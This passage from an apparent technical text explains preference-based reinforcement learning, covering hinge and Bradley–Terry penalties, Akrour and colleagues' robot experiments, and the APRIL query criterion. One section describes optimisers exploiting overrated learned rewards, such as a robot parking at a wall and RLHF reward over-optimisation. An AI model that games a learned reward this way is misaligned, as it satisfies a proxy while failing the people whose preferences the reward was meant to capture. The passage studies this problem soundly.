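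The extra pairs in a full ranking still matter when some constraints need slack. A run that the utility function places far too high is in the wrong order with many others and needs slack for each of them, so large errors add more slack than small ones. But pairs from the same ranking are not independent evidence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised November 2026) describes how this affected InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human rankings. People ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together, the scoring function overfitted. They fixed this by keeping each prompt's pairs together and averaging over them, so that a prompt with 36 pairs didn't count six times as much as a prompt with 6.

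The number of random comparisons needed to estimate a separate score for each of *N* items grows at least as fast as *N* log *N*, according to Sun and colleagues. Public leaderboards for chatbots easily meet this requirement. Sun and colleagues cite one with more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. In training data for a language model, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, which gives *N*/2 comparisons for *N* answers. Learning still works because the program estimates a function of the answer's features rather than a separate score for each answer, so one comparison also affects the scores of similar answers. The robot's utility function relies on the same principle, which is another reason the description of behaviour matters so much.

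### From the hinge penalty to the Bradley–Terry likelihood

Let *d* be the utility of the preferred run minus the utility of the other. The slack that the program penalizes is then max(0, 1 − *d*). This is called the hinge penalty because its graph slopes down to zero at the margin, *d* = 1, and stays flat beyond it.

Current systems mostly use a different penalty, which comes from a model of how people choose. Bradley and Terry proposed it in 1952, and statisticians used it to rank sports teams. It gives each item a positive strength *p*, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). If the strength is e raised to the power of the utility, this probability depends only on the difference:

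P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

The program looks for the utilities that make the expert's answers most probable. This is the same as minimising the logistic penalty, ln(1 + e^(−*d*)), summed over all pairs.

| Difference *d* | Hinge penalty | Logistic penalty | Predicted chance of this preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.31 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 62% |
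| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 98% |

The penalties in the two columns treat disagreement differently. Suppose ten people compare the same two runs and seven prefer run A. Leaving aside the preference for small weights, the logistic penalty is lowest when A's utility is 0.85 higher, which predicts that A wins 70% of the time. If nine of the ten prefer A, the best difference rises to 2.20. The hinge penalty is lowest at a difference of exactly 1 in both cases, because its minimum depends on which run has the majority but not on the size of that majority.

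The Bradley–Terry model gives utilities a unit, since a difference of 1 always means a 73% chance that the option with the higher utility is preferred. This unit measures how much judges agree, which can differ from how much the choice matters. If one robot reaches the exit a second before another, every judge may prefer it, and the model will then assign the two runs very different utilities even though a one-second lead hardly matters. If judges split evenly over a serious choice between speed and safety, the model will assign both runs about the same utility.

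The model also needs an assumption about why judges disagree. Sun and colleagues describe one version, in which every answer has a true score, each judge adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between these biases follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. A normal distribution would lead to the older Thurstone model instead. They do not consider Bradley–Terry necessary, and propose training ordinary classifiers that also preserve the order of the answers.

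For the river, the logistic penalty gives much the same result as the hinge. With C at 1 and the same preference for small weights, w is about (0, 0, 0.55, 0.47, 0.47, 0), and the demonstrated policies have utilities of 0, 0.55 and 1.48. State 6 still has a weight of 0, but all three pairs now influence the solution because the logistic penalty never quite reaches zero. For the same reason, the weights need some limit. If every pair is in the right order, doubling all the weights always lowers the penalty further, so without a limit they would grow indefinitely.

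Developers of language models call the fitted scoring function a reward model. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the default objective for training such models on pairs, and Lambert calls it canonical. Lambert adds that developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting. According to *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025), researchers often use the logistic penalty without mentioning the Bradley–Terry model. They then treat it as a convenient way to push two scores apart, much as Akrour and colleagues treated the hinge.

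The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the expert picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. If the three river policies have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the expert has a 67% chance of first picking the one that reaches state 5, and then a 73% chance of picking the one that reaches state 3, so the whole ranking has a probability of 49%. With two items, the model is identical to Bradley–Terry. A ranking of *t* items counts as *t* − 1 choices, so the program doesn't have to break it into *t*(*t* − 1)/2 overlapping pairs.

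Neither penalty takes into account how strongly the expert prefers one run to another. To use this information in training its Llama 2 language model, Meta brought back a margin that grew with the strength of the preference. Meta subtracted this margin from the difference in scores before applying the logistic penalty, so the reward model had to score two answers further apart when the preference between them was stronger. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, it helped less at larger scale.

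## How the robot improves its policy between rankings

The utility function scores behaviour, so the robot cannot calculate which change in its neural network's weights would raise the utility. During self-training, it instead tries many changes and runs the network with each one to observe the resulting behaviour.

### Trying out variants

Akrour and colleagues use an evolution strategy, a search method that improves a candidate through random changes. In their version, called (1+λ), one parent competes with λ (lambda) variants of itself in every round. With λ at 7, a round in the maze goes like this:

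1. The program makes seven copies of the parent's 121 weights and adds a random number to each weight. The random numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero.
2. The robot runs each variant for 2,000 time steps and describes the run by its sensorimotor states.
3. The program scores each description by a criterion called F, which combines the utility with a bonus for new behaviour.
4. The best of the eight becomes the parent of the next round.

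The program adjusts the size of the random changes according to the results. The bell curve starts with a variance of 0.3, so a typical change is about 0.55, which is large for weights that start between −1 and 1. The program multiplies the variance by 1.5 after an improvement and by 1.5^(−1/4), about 0.9, otherwise. Four failures cancel one success, so the variance stays level when one attempt in five succeeds. If successes are more frequent, the variance grows and the search takes larger steps.

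After ten rounds, the policy with the highest F becomes the next demonstration. The expert never sees the others.

### Utility plus diversity

The criterion is

F(μ) = J(μ) + α · E(μ)

J is the utility function, and E measures how much a run differs from the demonstrations in the archive. The weight α sets how much this difference counts. E is necessary because J gives zero weight to any state the robot has never visited.

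To compare two runs, the program counts the states that only the first run visited (*a*), those that only the second visited (*b*) and those that both visited (*c*):

Δ = (a + b − c) / (√(a + c) · √(b + c))

Δ is −1 for two runs that visited exactly the same states, and 2 for two runs that visited equally many states with none in common. The robot that turned at the wall visited states 1, 2 and 3, and the robot that spun on open floor visited states 1 and 4, so *a* is 2, *b* is 1, *c* is 1 and Δ is 0.82. E is the smallest Δ between the new run and any demonstration in the archive, so a variant must differ from all of them to score well.

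Δ does not depend on how long a run spent in each state. A single step in a new state raises E as much as a thousand steps there, whereas J depends on the fraction of time spent in each state.

In the river, the robot had demonstrated policies that reached states 2, 3 and 5, and J rated state 6 no higher than state 5. Adding E gives these scores:

| Furthest state | J | E | F with α = 1 | F with α = 3 |
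|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (demonstrated) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 (demonstrated) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 0.83 | −0.51 |
| 5 (demonstrated) | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.73 | 1.27 | −0.19 |

When α is 1, the policy that reaches state 6 scores highest. It ties with the best demonstration on utility but has a higher diversity score, −0.73 against −1. When α is 3, the policy that never leaves state 1 scores highest. The change occurs at an α of about 2.74, where 2 − 0.73α falls to zero.

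The policy that stays in state 1 discovers no new states, since every robot starts there. It can still get a good diversity score, because missing a state that the others visited counts the same in Δ as visiting a new one.

The program adjusts α after each ranking. If the new demonstration is better than the previous one, the program multiplies α by a constant *c* greater than 1 (unrelated to the *c* in Δ). Otherwise it divides α by *c* to the power 1/*p*, so that *p* failures cancel one success. Akrour and colleagues do not report the values of *c* and *p*. If *c* were 1.5 and *p* were 4, for example, a success would raise α from 1 to 1.5 and four failures would bring it back to 1.

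The robot explores more after a success and less after a failure. This rule follows the same logic as the variance of the random changes, because frequent success suggests that the robot has been exploring too little. But a robot that is stuck explores less and less, even when only something new would help.

### The first two demonstrations

The loop needs two ranked demonstrations before it can fit a utility function. Random weights usually produce dull behaviour, and an expert can hardly rank two robots that both spin on the spot. Akrour and colleagues therefore look for a first policy that experiences as much as possible. They choose the one with the highest entropy:

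−Σ μ[i] · ln μ[i]

Entropy is high when the robot divides its time evenly among many states during a run and zero when it spends all its time in one. It is 0.99 for the robot that turned at the wall, described by (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0), and 0.67 for the spinning robot, described by (0.4, 0, 0, 0.6). The second policy is the one with the greatest Δ from the first. The expert then compares two clearly different runs, and the answer gives the robot information about many states at once.

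### A proof for the river

In a river with *N* states, a policy is a list of *N* choices between left and right, so the search flips each choice with probability 1/*N* instead of adding noise to weights. Akrour and colleagues prove that this search keeps moving towards the goal for any *N*.

The first half of the proof concerns generating a better policy. Suppose the best demonstration reached state ℓ, because its policy goes left there. To get further, the search has to flip that choice and leave the ℓ − 1 earlier choices alone. The probability of this is

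(1/*N*) · (1 − 1/*N*)^(ℓ−1)

Since (1 − 1/*N*)^(*N*−1) is greater than 1/*e*, or about 0.37, the probability that a variant is better is at least 1/(*eN*). With six states and a best demonstration that reached state 5, this lower bound is 6.1% and the actual probability is 8.0%. A round of seven variants would include a better policy 44% of the time.

The second half shows that the program will select this policy. The new policy has the same utility as the best demonstration, because all weights beyond state ℓ are zero. Every archived policy has an E of −1, and the new one has a higher E, so it scores higher than all of them. The remaining policies, which have not been demonstrated and stop short of state ℓ, have a utility lower by more than 1/*N*. Their diversity has an upper limit, so the program cannot select them if α is small enough.

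The adaptation rule does not guarantee a small enough α, since each success raises it. In the six-state example, though, an α of 3 would lead to only one extra demonstration. The robot would demonstrate the policy that stays in state 1, and the expert would rank it last. The new constraint gives state 2 a weight of 1, so the policies that reach states 5 and 6 now have a utility of 3. Staying in state 1 has a utility of 0 and, because that policy is now in the archive, an E of −1. The policy that reaches state 6 then scores highest, even if α stays at 3.

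The proof covers only the river problem, and the evidence for the maze is experimental. In the river problem, the description contains exactly what the expert cares about, the expert never makes a mistake, and flipping a single choice is enough to improve the policy. In the maze, none of the robot's sensor readings shows how far it has come, and improving the policy may require changing many weights together.

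### The 2011 experiments

Akrour and colleagues ran three experiments in Roborobo, a publicly available robot simulator, with a program in place of the expert. They compared the full method with two simpler searches, averaging the results over 41 independent runs. In Expert-Only, the expert judges the candidates directly, without a utility function. Novelty search does not use preferences and always demonstrates the candidate that differs most from its nearest neighbours in the archive.

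The first experiment used a two-dimensional river, a 4×4 grid with 6,334 distinguishable behaviours. The robot starts in the lower left corner and should reach the upper right corner and stay there. Because the grid is small, the researchers could check every behaviour instead of using the evolution strategy.

Novelty search found its first optimal policy at about the 20th demonstration, while the full method needed about 30. But over the first 100 demonstrations, novelty search found two optimal policies on average and the full method found about 25. Nothing in novelty search keeps it near a good policy once it has found one. The full method returns to what the expert liked, which matters only if the user wants several good policies to choose from. The diversity bonus was also important to the full method's performance on the grid.

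In the maze, a robot that takes no wrong turns needs about 1,000 of the 2,000 steps to reach the green zone. The full method needed 39 demonstrations and Expert-Only needed 140, a speed-up of 3.6. Novelty search did worse than Expert-Only. A robot can behave in far more ways in the maze than on a 16-square grid, and most of them don't bring it near the zone. Akrour and colleagues conclude that novelty search may not scale to large policy spaces.

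They also used the maze to compare the two descriptions of a policy, removing the diversity bonus so that any difference would come from the utility function. A function fitted to the 121 weights learned very little, while one fitted to the time fractions improved steadily. Everything else in the two versions was the same, so this is the clearest evidence in the paper that learning depends on describing a policy by its behaviour.

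In the third experiment, two robots controlled by the same policy had to explore an arena together, starting from different random positions. The program counted the distinct 25×25 tiles that either robot explored while the two were less than 100 units apart, and ranked the run with more tiles higher. Most policies make the robots wander, so they are seldom close to each other. The full method was about ten times faster than Expert-Only, and novelty search came slightly but significantly behind Expert-Only.

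Useful runs are rare, which may explain the larger speed-up. When most candidates explore almost nothing together, asking the expert about each one wastes most of the answers, so a filter saves more questions. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Carefully choosing the first two policies hardly helped. In the maze, after the first few demonstrations, the method did just as well when it had started with two random policies. With two robots, the careful choice may even have hurt performance later on. An informative first comparison seems to lose its value quickly once dozens of others follow.

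The idea has nevertheless returned in methods that use deep neural networks. *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024), a talk on the state of the field, describes a 2021 method in which the agent first explores by itself, with a reward for visiting states unlike those it has seen. This reduced the number of answers needed in several simulated walking tasks. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses such a pre-training phase. These methods choose their questions from stored trajectories, so having varied trajectories helps throughout early training, whereas the 2011 method got only two demonstrations from its special start.

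### The cost in robot runs

The 39 demonstrations include only what the expert sees. Between two demonstrations in the maze, the robot runs 7 policy variants in each of 10 rounds, or 70 in total. Over 39 demonstrations, this comes to about 2,700 runs and 5.5 million time steps. The two-robot experiment used 5 rounds, so each demonstration took 35 runs.

Expert-Only shows its candidates to the expert, so its 140 demonstrations take roughly 140 runs. The full method therefore needs about a quarter as many expert judgements but almost 20 times as many runs.

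Whether this is a good exchange depends on how scarce the expert's time and the robot's time are. Suppose the robot takes ten steps per second, so that a run lasts 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The expert would then watch for a little over two hours instead of almost eight, but the robot would need more than six days of continuous driving instead of eight hours. The extra driving hardly matters in a simulator, but Akrour and colleagues designed the method for robots that do not have one. On a real robot, batteries run down, motors wear out and something has to return the robot to the start after each run. When the same group trained a real robot in 2013, the expert put it back by hand after every demonstration, which would be impractical for 2,700 runs.

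Noise increases the number of runs needed, because a single run may score well by luck. For the simulated cancer treatment of 2012, Akrour and colleagues averaged each candidate's score over 11 trajectories. At that rate, the maze would take about 30,000 runs. They suggested saving runs by dropping unpromising candidates early. In the 2011 paper, they had already listed the length of the self-training phase as something to adjust in later work.

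### Turning the weights into rewards

The later papers avoid most of these runs. Since each weight acts as a reward for time spent in a state, the robot can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those rewards. In 2013, Akrour and colleagues used policy iteration. The program calculates how much reward the current policy would collect from each state onwards, then changes the policy to take the action expected to lead to the most reward in each state. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing.

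These calculations need a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. With a model, the robot can train itself without moving. In the 2013 experiment, where a small robot learned to approach another one, the researchers supplied the model, and the demonstrations took almost all of the time. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues estimated the model from random moves. They used 1,000 moves for a grid of 25 squares, 33,000 for balancing a pole on a cart, and 1,000 for Nao, a humanoid robot that learned to reach a target position such as a raised hand. Nao needed 10 comparisons when the problem had 13 states and 24 comparisons when it had 20 states.

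The tasks are simpler than the maze, but the reduction from 5.5 million steps is still large. The robot can also keep using the same model when a new ranking changes the weights. The program repeats the calculation with the new rewards, whereas an evolution strategy has to run a new set of variants.

However, the weights have to come from a description that counts time. The river's description records only whether the robot visited a state. Its weights were (0, 0, 1, ½, ½, 0), and a robot that collected them as rewards at every step would earn the most by moving back and forth between states 3 and 4 forever, averaging ¾ per step and never reaching the goal.

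A transition model also requires states that predict what comes next. The maze robot's states do not, because open floor looks the same to its sensors everywhere. Driving forward from "open floor" may lead to a wall in one place and to the green zone in another, and a model based on these states would average the two outcomes.

The calculation can fail even with good states. When Akrour and colleagues applied a version of policy iteration for continuous states to riding a simulated bicycle, it did not produce a decent policy from the learned utility function. They attribute the failure to how the method estimates future reward, which keeps the average squared error low even though the policy's quality depends on the largest error. They went back to an evolution strategy, which searched the 210 weights of a neural network in a simulator, and needed about 15 comparisons.

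Akrour describes a similar difficulty with current methods for deep networks. It is hard for these methods to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem between two questions, so they usually train one policy continuously and draw the questions from trajectories it has already produced. In 2024, he wrote that they need more than 500 answers, orders of magnitude more than the older methods that search for a good question.

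### When the search exploits the utility function

The fitted utility function can overrate a behaviour, and the more the robot searches, the more likely it is to find one that scores highly only because it is overrated.

In the example of the robot at the wall, "wall ahead" had the highest weight after the first ranking, 0.57, compared with 0.38 for open floor. The robot can therefore maximize its utility by driving up to a wall and staying there. If it spends one step on open floor and nine in front of the wall, its description is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) and its utility is 0.55, which is higher than the 0.47 for the run that the expert liked.

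If the robot demonstrates this policy and the expert ranks it last, the program fits the weights again. With C at 100, they become (2.03, −1.29, 1.07, −1.28). This one ranking has corrected the error, since the weight for "wall ahead" is now negative and the parked robot has a utility of −0.95. But open floor now has by far the highest weight, so the next self-training phase may produce a robot that drives in wide circles and never goes near a wall. If the expert dislikes that too, they will have to show it in another ranking.

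Something similar happened in one of the five runs with the real robot in 2013. At the third comparison, the expert mistakenly preferred a trajectory that spent much less time at the goal. This raised the weight of "nothing in sight" above all the others, and policy iteration then found a policy suited to those weights. Akrour and colleagues report that the robot recovered one iteration later.

This problem can occur even when the learned reward fits the rankings well. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) shows that a learned reward can have a low error on its training data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one. The main reason is that optimisation changes which situations the agent encounters, so the reward has to score behaviour unlike anything in the data. The parked robot is an example, because neither of the first two demonstrations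 showed a robot standing still at a wall.

One remedy is to search less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point lowers true performance, and derives an early-stopping rule that provably avoids this decline. The 2011 method's ten rounds also limit the search, although Akrour and colleagues do not present them as a safeguard.

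How much search a given number of rankings can support is a question that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer for language models. They let *M* be the number of comparisons and *K* a measure of how far the search moves the model's answers away from those of the original model. The achievable improvement then grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

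The logarithm arises because the best of many random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so even someone who learned the exact quality of every answer could gain no more than the best of 2*M* draws. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm of *M*, the comparisons provide no more information to guide the search, so searching further can only exploit errors.

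To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human judge and trained much smaller models on its preferences, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the formula's dependence on *M* explained 99% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 80% for square-root growth and 57% for linear growth. A plain logarithm fit almost exactly as well, so for this model the slow growth is better established than its precise form. Under the formula, ignoring its constants, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

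The law assumes that someone chooses the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers are good, so it may be too pessimistic for a robot that keeps asking the expert for new rankings. In the 2011 loop, each new ranking concerns the behaviour the search has just found. Aouad and colleagues leave comparisons that aren't chosen in advance to future work.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a loop of this kind on a small language model. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it. A larger reward model was used as the judge. In the first round, strong optimisation pushed the true score below zero. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive under equally strong optimisation, and the gap between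 the learned and true scores had narrowed. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every design they tried.

Wolf and colleagues found that training on the preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, which supports keeping a complete archive in the 2011 design. They also found that a language model that had over-optimised was hard to repair. When they continued training from the previous round's model, its average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was new. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. In the river proof, the search starts from the demonstration the expert ranked best, so a policy the expert ranked low does not become the next parent. This gives some of the same protection without starting over.

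The expert's rankings also correct only the mistakes that this particular robot made. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can work for the agent that trained alongside it and fail when a new agent learns from it. The new agent may try things that the first one never did, and no ranking has corrected the reward for those behaviors. This weakens the suggestion by Akrour and colleagues that robots with different kinds of policies could share a utility function. The function may transfer in principle, but the second robot would probably need rankings of its own policies.

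The loop corrects overrated behaviours much more readily than underrated ones. Self-training finds behaviours that the utility function overrates, so the expert can reject them, but the robot avoids behaviours that the function underrates, so the expert may never see them. After the parked robot's demonstration, for example, time spent facing a wall counts heavily against a policy. The expert might want a robot that inspects walls closely, but such a robot would now score badly. Only the diversity bonus could still lead to the expert seeing it, and that bonus doesn't depend on what the expert is likely to prefer.

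## Choosing which policy to show the expert next

The 2011 method needs its diversity bonus because the fitted weights give every unvisited state a neutral value. The expert might value state 6 of the river highly or want the robot to avoid it, and a single set of weights cannot represent this uncertainty.

In 2012, Akrour and colleagues replaced the bonus with a criterion that can. Their new method, APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), mainly changes how the robot scores candidate policies during self-training.

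### The version space

APRIL considers every utility function that agrees with the rankings so far, rather than a single fitted one. This set is called the version space. Ignoring the margin, the river rankings require w[3] > 0 and w[4] + w[5] > 0, while w[1], w[2] and w[6] can have any value. Each new ranking adds a condition and removes part of the version space.

A candidate policy splits the version space into the functions that rate it above the best demonstration so far and the functions that don't. Suppose all directions of w were equally likely before the first ranking. The policy that reaches state 6 beats the one that reaches state 5 whenever w[6] is positive, which is true in half of the version space. The policy that stops at state 4 wins only if w[5] is negative, which is true in a quarter of the version space because w[4] + w[5] has to be positive. The policy that stays in state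 1 wins only if the weights of states 2 to 5 add up to less than zero, which is true in a twelfth.

One way to choose a question is to pick the one that splits the remaining candidate utility functions most evenly, so that either answer rules out many of them. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, trained a robot arm with this kind of rule. They note that such methods usually take a long time to find the rough region that contains the true function, but are very effective after that. They therefore began with recordings of a person steering the arm, but nobody can supply comparable recordings for a swarm.

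Two bad policies can also split the version space as evenly as two good ones. The robot has to find a policy the expert likes, which it can do without knowing how the expert would rank all the bad ones.

### Expected utility of selection

APRIL's criterion approximates the expected utility of selection, or EUS. This is the average utility of whichever of the two demonstrations the expert turns out to prefer:

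EUS(x) = average over the version space of max(⟨w, x⟩, ⟨w, x\*⟩)

Here x describes the candidate's behaviour and x\* describes the best demonstration so far. Taking the maximum of their utilities gives a candidate credit for visiting unexplored states. If w[6] is equally likely to be +1 or −1, going on to state 6 changes the utility by 0 on average, but the robot can keep its previous best policy if the expert dislikes the result. The better of the two policies therefore gains 1 in one case and 0 in the other, or ½ on average.

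This differs from choosing the policy with the highest expected utility, as a small example shows. Suppose the expert is equally likely to want the robot to explore or to follow walls, and the robot can choose from five policies.

| Policy | Utility if the expert wants exploring | Utility if the expert wants wall-following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy explorer | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Clumsy wall-follower | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
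| Good explorer | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Good wall-follower | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the robot shows the good explorer and the good wall-follower, the expert will pick a policy worth 8 in either case, so the EUS of this pair is 8. Pairing the compromise with either of them gives an EUS of only 7, even though the compromise has the highest average.

Another measure of a question's value, the expected posterior utility (EPU), is based on what the robot could do after hearing the answer. For the two clumsy robots, the EUS is only 3, but the EPU is 8, because the answer reveals what the expert wants and the robot can then switch to the matching good policy. EPU is the right measure if the robot has one question left. But it takes a lot of computation, since the robot has to search for the best policy twice for every pair it considers, once for each possible answer.

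Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, show that when the expert answers without error, a pair with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU. The robot can therefore use EUS, which takes less computation. To prove this, they replace each option in a question with the best policy the robot could choose if the expert picked that option. In the example, this replaces the clumsy robots with the good ones. An expert who picks the better of the new options does at least as well as a robot that hears the old answer and then chooses, so the EUS of the new pair is at least the EPU of the old one. For any single pair, EPU is never lower than EUS, because the robot could always choose the option the expert picked. The two measures therefore have the same maximum.

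Viappiani and Boutilier considered product recommendations, where a shop wants to display products the customer may buy and also learn what the customer likes. They conclude that the same set of products does both. In their tests with 506 products, finding the best set took two weeks using EPU and two days using EUS. Repeating the replacement step until the set stopped changing took 0.05 seconds, but it can stop at a set that isn't the best. Under one common model of mistaken answers, the best set to display is still a nearly optimal question.

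The theorem covers only the next question and assumes the robot can choose both options. In APRIL, one option is always the best demonstration so far. Suppose this is the clumsy explorer. The compromise then has the highest EUS, 6, compared with 5.5 for the good wall-follower. But the expert will prefer the compromise in either case, so the robot learns nothing from the answer about what the expert wants. It would have learned this by showing the good wall-follower instead. In the next round, the compromise is the best demonstration so far, either good specialist has an EUS of 7, and the robot asks the informative question one round late. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues argued that the loss from fixing one option is limited because the best demonstration already has a high expected utility, but they left a proof for later work.

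### The approximation in APRIL

The exact EUS is an average over a version space that can have hundreds of dimensions, and the robot would have to compute it for every candidate. APRIL replaces the average with two fits. For the first, it adds a constraint that the expert prefers the candidate to the ordering constraints already in the archive, and fits weights w⁺ with the ranking support vector machine. For the second, it adds the opposite constraint instead and fits w⁻. Each set of weights stands in for the whole part of the version space in which the corresponding answer is correct.

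The two answers are seldom equally likely, so the program also needs a rough probability for each. It uses the inverse of the objective value F, which is half the sum of squared weights plus the price of any slack. An answer that fits badly with earlier rankings requires large weights or slack. Its F is then high, and the answer counts for little. The approximate criterion for one run of a candidate is

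AEUS(x) = ⟨w⁺, x⟩ / F(w⁺) + ⟨w⁻, x\*⟩ / F(w⁻)

In the river, the best demonstration reached state 5. The three policies that the robot has not yet demonstrated score as follows.

| Candidate reaches | w⁺ | F(w⁺) | w⁻ | F(w⁻) | AEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 6 | (0, 0, 1, ½, ½, 1) | 1.25 | (0, 0, 1, ½, ½, −1) | 1.25 | 3/1.25 + 2/1.25 = 4 |
| State 4 | (0, 0, 1, 2, −1, 0) | 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 3/3 + 2/1 = 3 |
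| State 1 | (0, −3, 1, ½, ½, 0) | 5.25 | (0, 0, 1, ½, ½, 0) | 0.75 | 0/5.25 + 2/0.75 ≈ 2.67 |

APRIL selects the policy that reaches the goal, and it has no diversity weight to adjust. Under the 2011 criterion, a diversity weight of 3 would have sent the robot back to state 1. APRIL ranks state 1 last because the expert would prefer it only if they disliked state 2 strongly enough to cancel everything the rankings have shown about states 3 to 5.

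The river is small enough to check the approximation against the exact values. Dividing each inverse by the sum of the two gives the candidates a 50%, 25% and 12.5% chance of winning, while their exact shares of the version space are 50%, 25% and 8.3%. If each weight comes from a standard bell curve before the rankings rule some values out, the exact EUS is 2.33 for state 6, 2.04 for state 4 and 1.97 for state 1, so the approximation puts them in the correct order. The AEUS values are not utilities, because the inverses don't add up to 1.

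The approximation is less reliable in larger problems. The support vector machine finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside each part of the version space, whereas the average utility depends on the centre of mass, and the two points tend to move apart as the number of dimensions grows. Akrour and colleagues also acknowledge that AEUS, unlike EUS, is not guaranteed to choose near-optimal questions.

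### How well APRIL worked

Akrour and colleagues first tested the criterion on an artificial ranking problem without a robot. They drew a hidden utility function at random and generated 1,000 points, each representing a behaviour. In each round, the program chose a point, and a simulated expert compared it with the best point so far. They varied the number of dimensions from 10 to 100 and averaged the results over 101 runs.

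AEUS came close to a direct estimate of EUS from 10,000 sampled utility functions, and it deteriorated only gradually as the number of dimensions increased. The direct estimate deteriorated too, because 10,000 samples cover a large space thinly. Random choice caught up as the number of dimensions grew. A simple rule that picked the point with the largest single coordinate did surprisingly well early on, especially in few dimensions, probably because the researchers generated points whose coordinates' absolute values added up to 1, so the ideal point would have only one nonzero coordinate. The narrowing lead over random choice is a reason for caution about extending these results to the 2011 robots, which could have several hundred sensorimotor states, well beyond the range of this test.

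The other two tests used standard control problems. In the cancer treatment problem, a policy sets a drug dose every month for a year. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but increases toxicity, and the simulated patient can die. The program that simulated the expert ranked a treatment higher if the sum of tumour size and toxicity was lower at the end. In the mountain car problem, the program ranked higher the run that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the run that came closer.

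APRIL caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings in both the mountain car and cancer problems. Inverse reinforcement learning had the advantage of starting with an expert's trajectory. APRIL received only one yes-or-no answer per demonstration, so about 15 answers made up for the missing trajectory. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that searched without a fitted utility function, did not catch up on the mountain car within the tested number of demonstrations and stayed far from the target in the cancer problem.

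These results support the claim that the method can learn from few rankings, but they do not show how much the new criterion contributed. Akrour and colleagues did not run the 2011 method, or APRIL with randomly chosen candidates, on either control problem. CMA-ES lacks both the utility function and the new criterion, so its poor results could be due to the absence of either.

### Averaging over utility functions

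In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour and colleagues returned to the exact form of EUS. They averaged over a probability distribution of utility functions, which allowed for mistaken answers, instead of fitting two representative functions.

This leaves the problem of finding the policy with the highest EUS. Their search turns it into a series of ordinary problems, each with a single utility function to maximise:

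1. Draw one utility function from the distribution and find the best policy for it.
2. Collect the utility functions under which this policy beats the best demonstration so far, and take their average.
3. Find the best policy for that average, and repeat from step 2.

The EUS never falls from one repetition to the next, but the search can stop at a local optimum. Suppose the clumsy explorer is the best policy so far in the five-policy example. If the first function drawn favours wall-following, the search finds the good wall-follower and stays there, with an EUS of 5.5. If it favours exploring, the search first finds the good explorer. This policy beats the clumsy explorer under both functions, so the next step averages the two functions and finds the compromise policy, with an EUS of 6. Akrour and colleagues restarted the search ten times and kept the best result. Each restart took fewer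 than ten repetitions.

As mentioned earlier, the 2014 tasks needed few comparisons. How much these numbers reveal about human experts depends on who gave the answers.

| Task | Comparisons needed | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | a program that preferred the longer run, with some errors |
| Riding a bicycle | 15 | apparently a program, since the results refer to preset error levels |
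| Nao robot, 13 states | 10 | not stated |
| Nao robot, 20 states | 24 | not stated |

For Nao, the poster by Akrour and colleagues mentions training "in-situ" and says all the experts, including the researchers, made mistakes. This suggests that people judged the robot, but neither the paper nor the poster states this directly. The Nao results are averages over only five runs. So none of the four figures is clear evidence of how many comparisons a person would need.

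### Learning policies without a utility function

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, assume that the expert has a target policy in mind. They keep a probability distribution over possible target policies rather than fitting a utility function.

A question consists of two short runs from the same starting state. In their model, the expert prefers the run that looks more like what the target policy would have done from there. To measure the resemblance, the program adds up the distances between states and between actions, step by step, and averages over possible runs of the target policy. If *d*(A) and *d*(B) are the resulting distances for runs A and B, then

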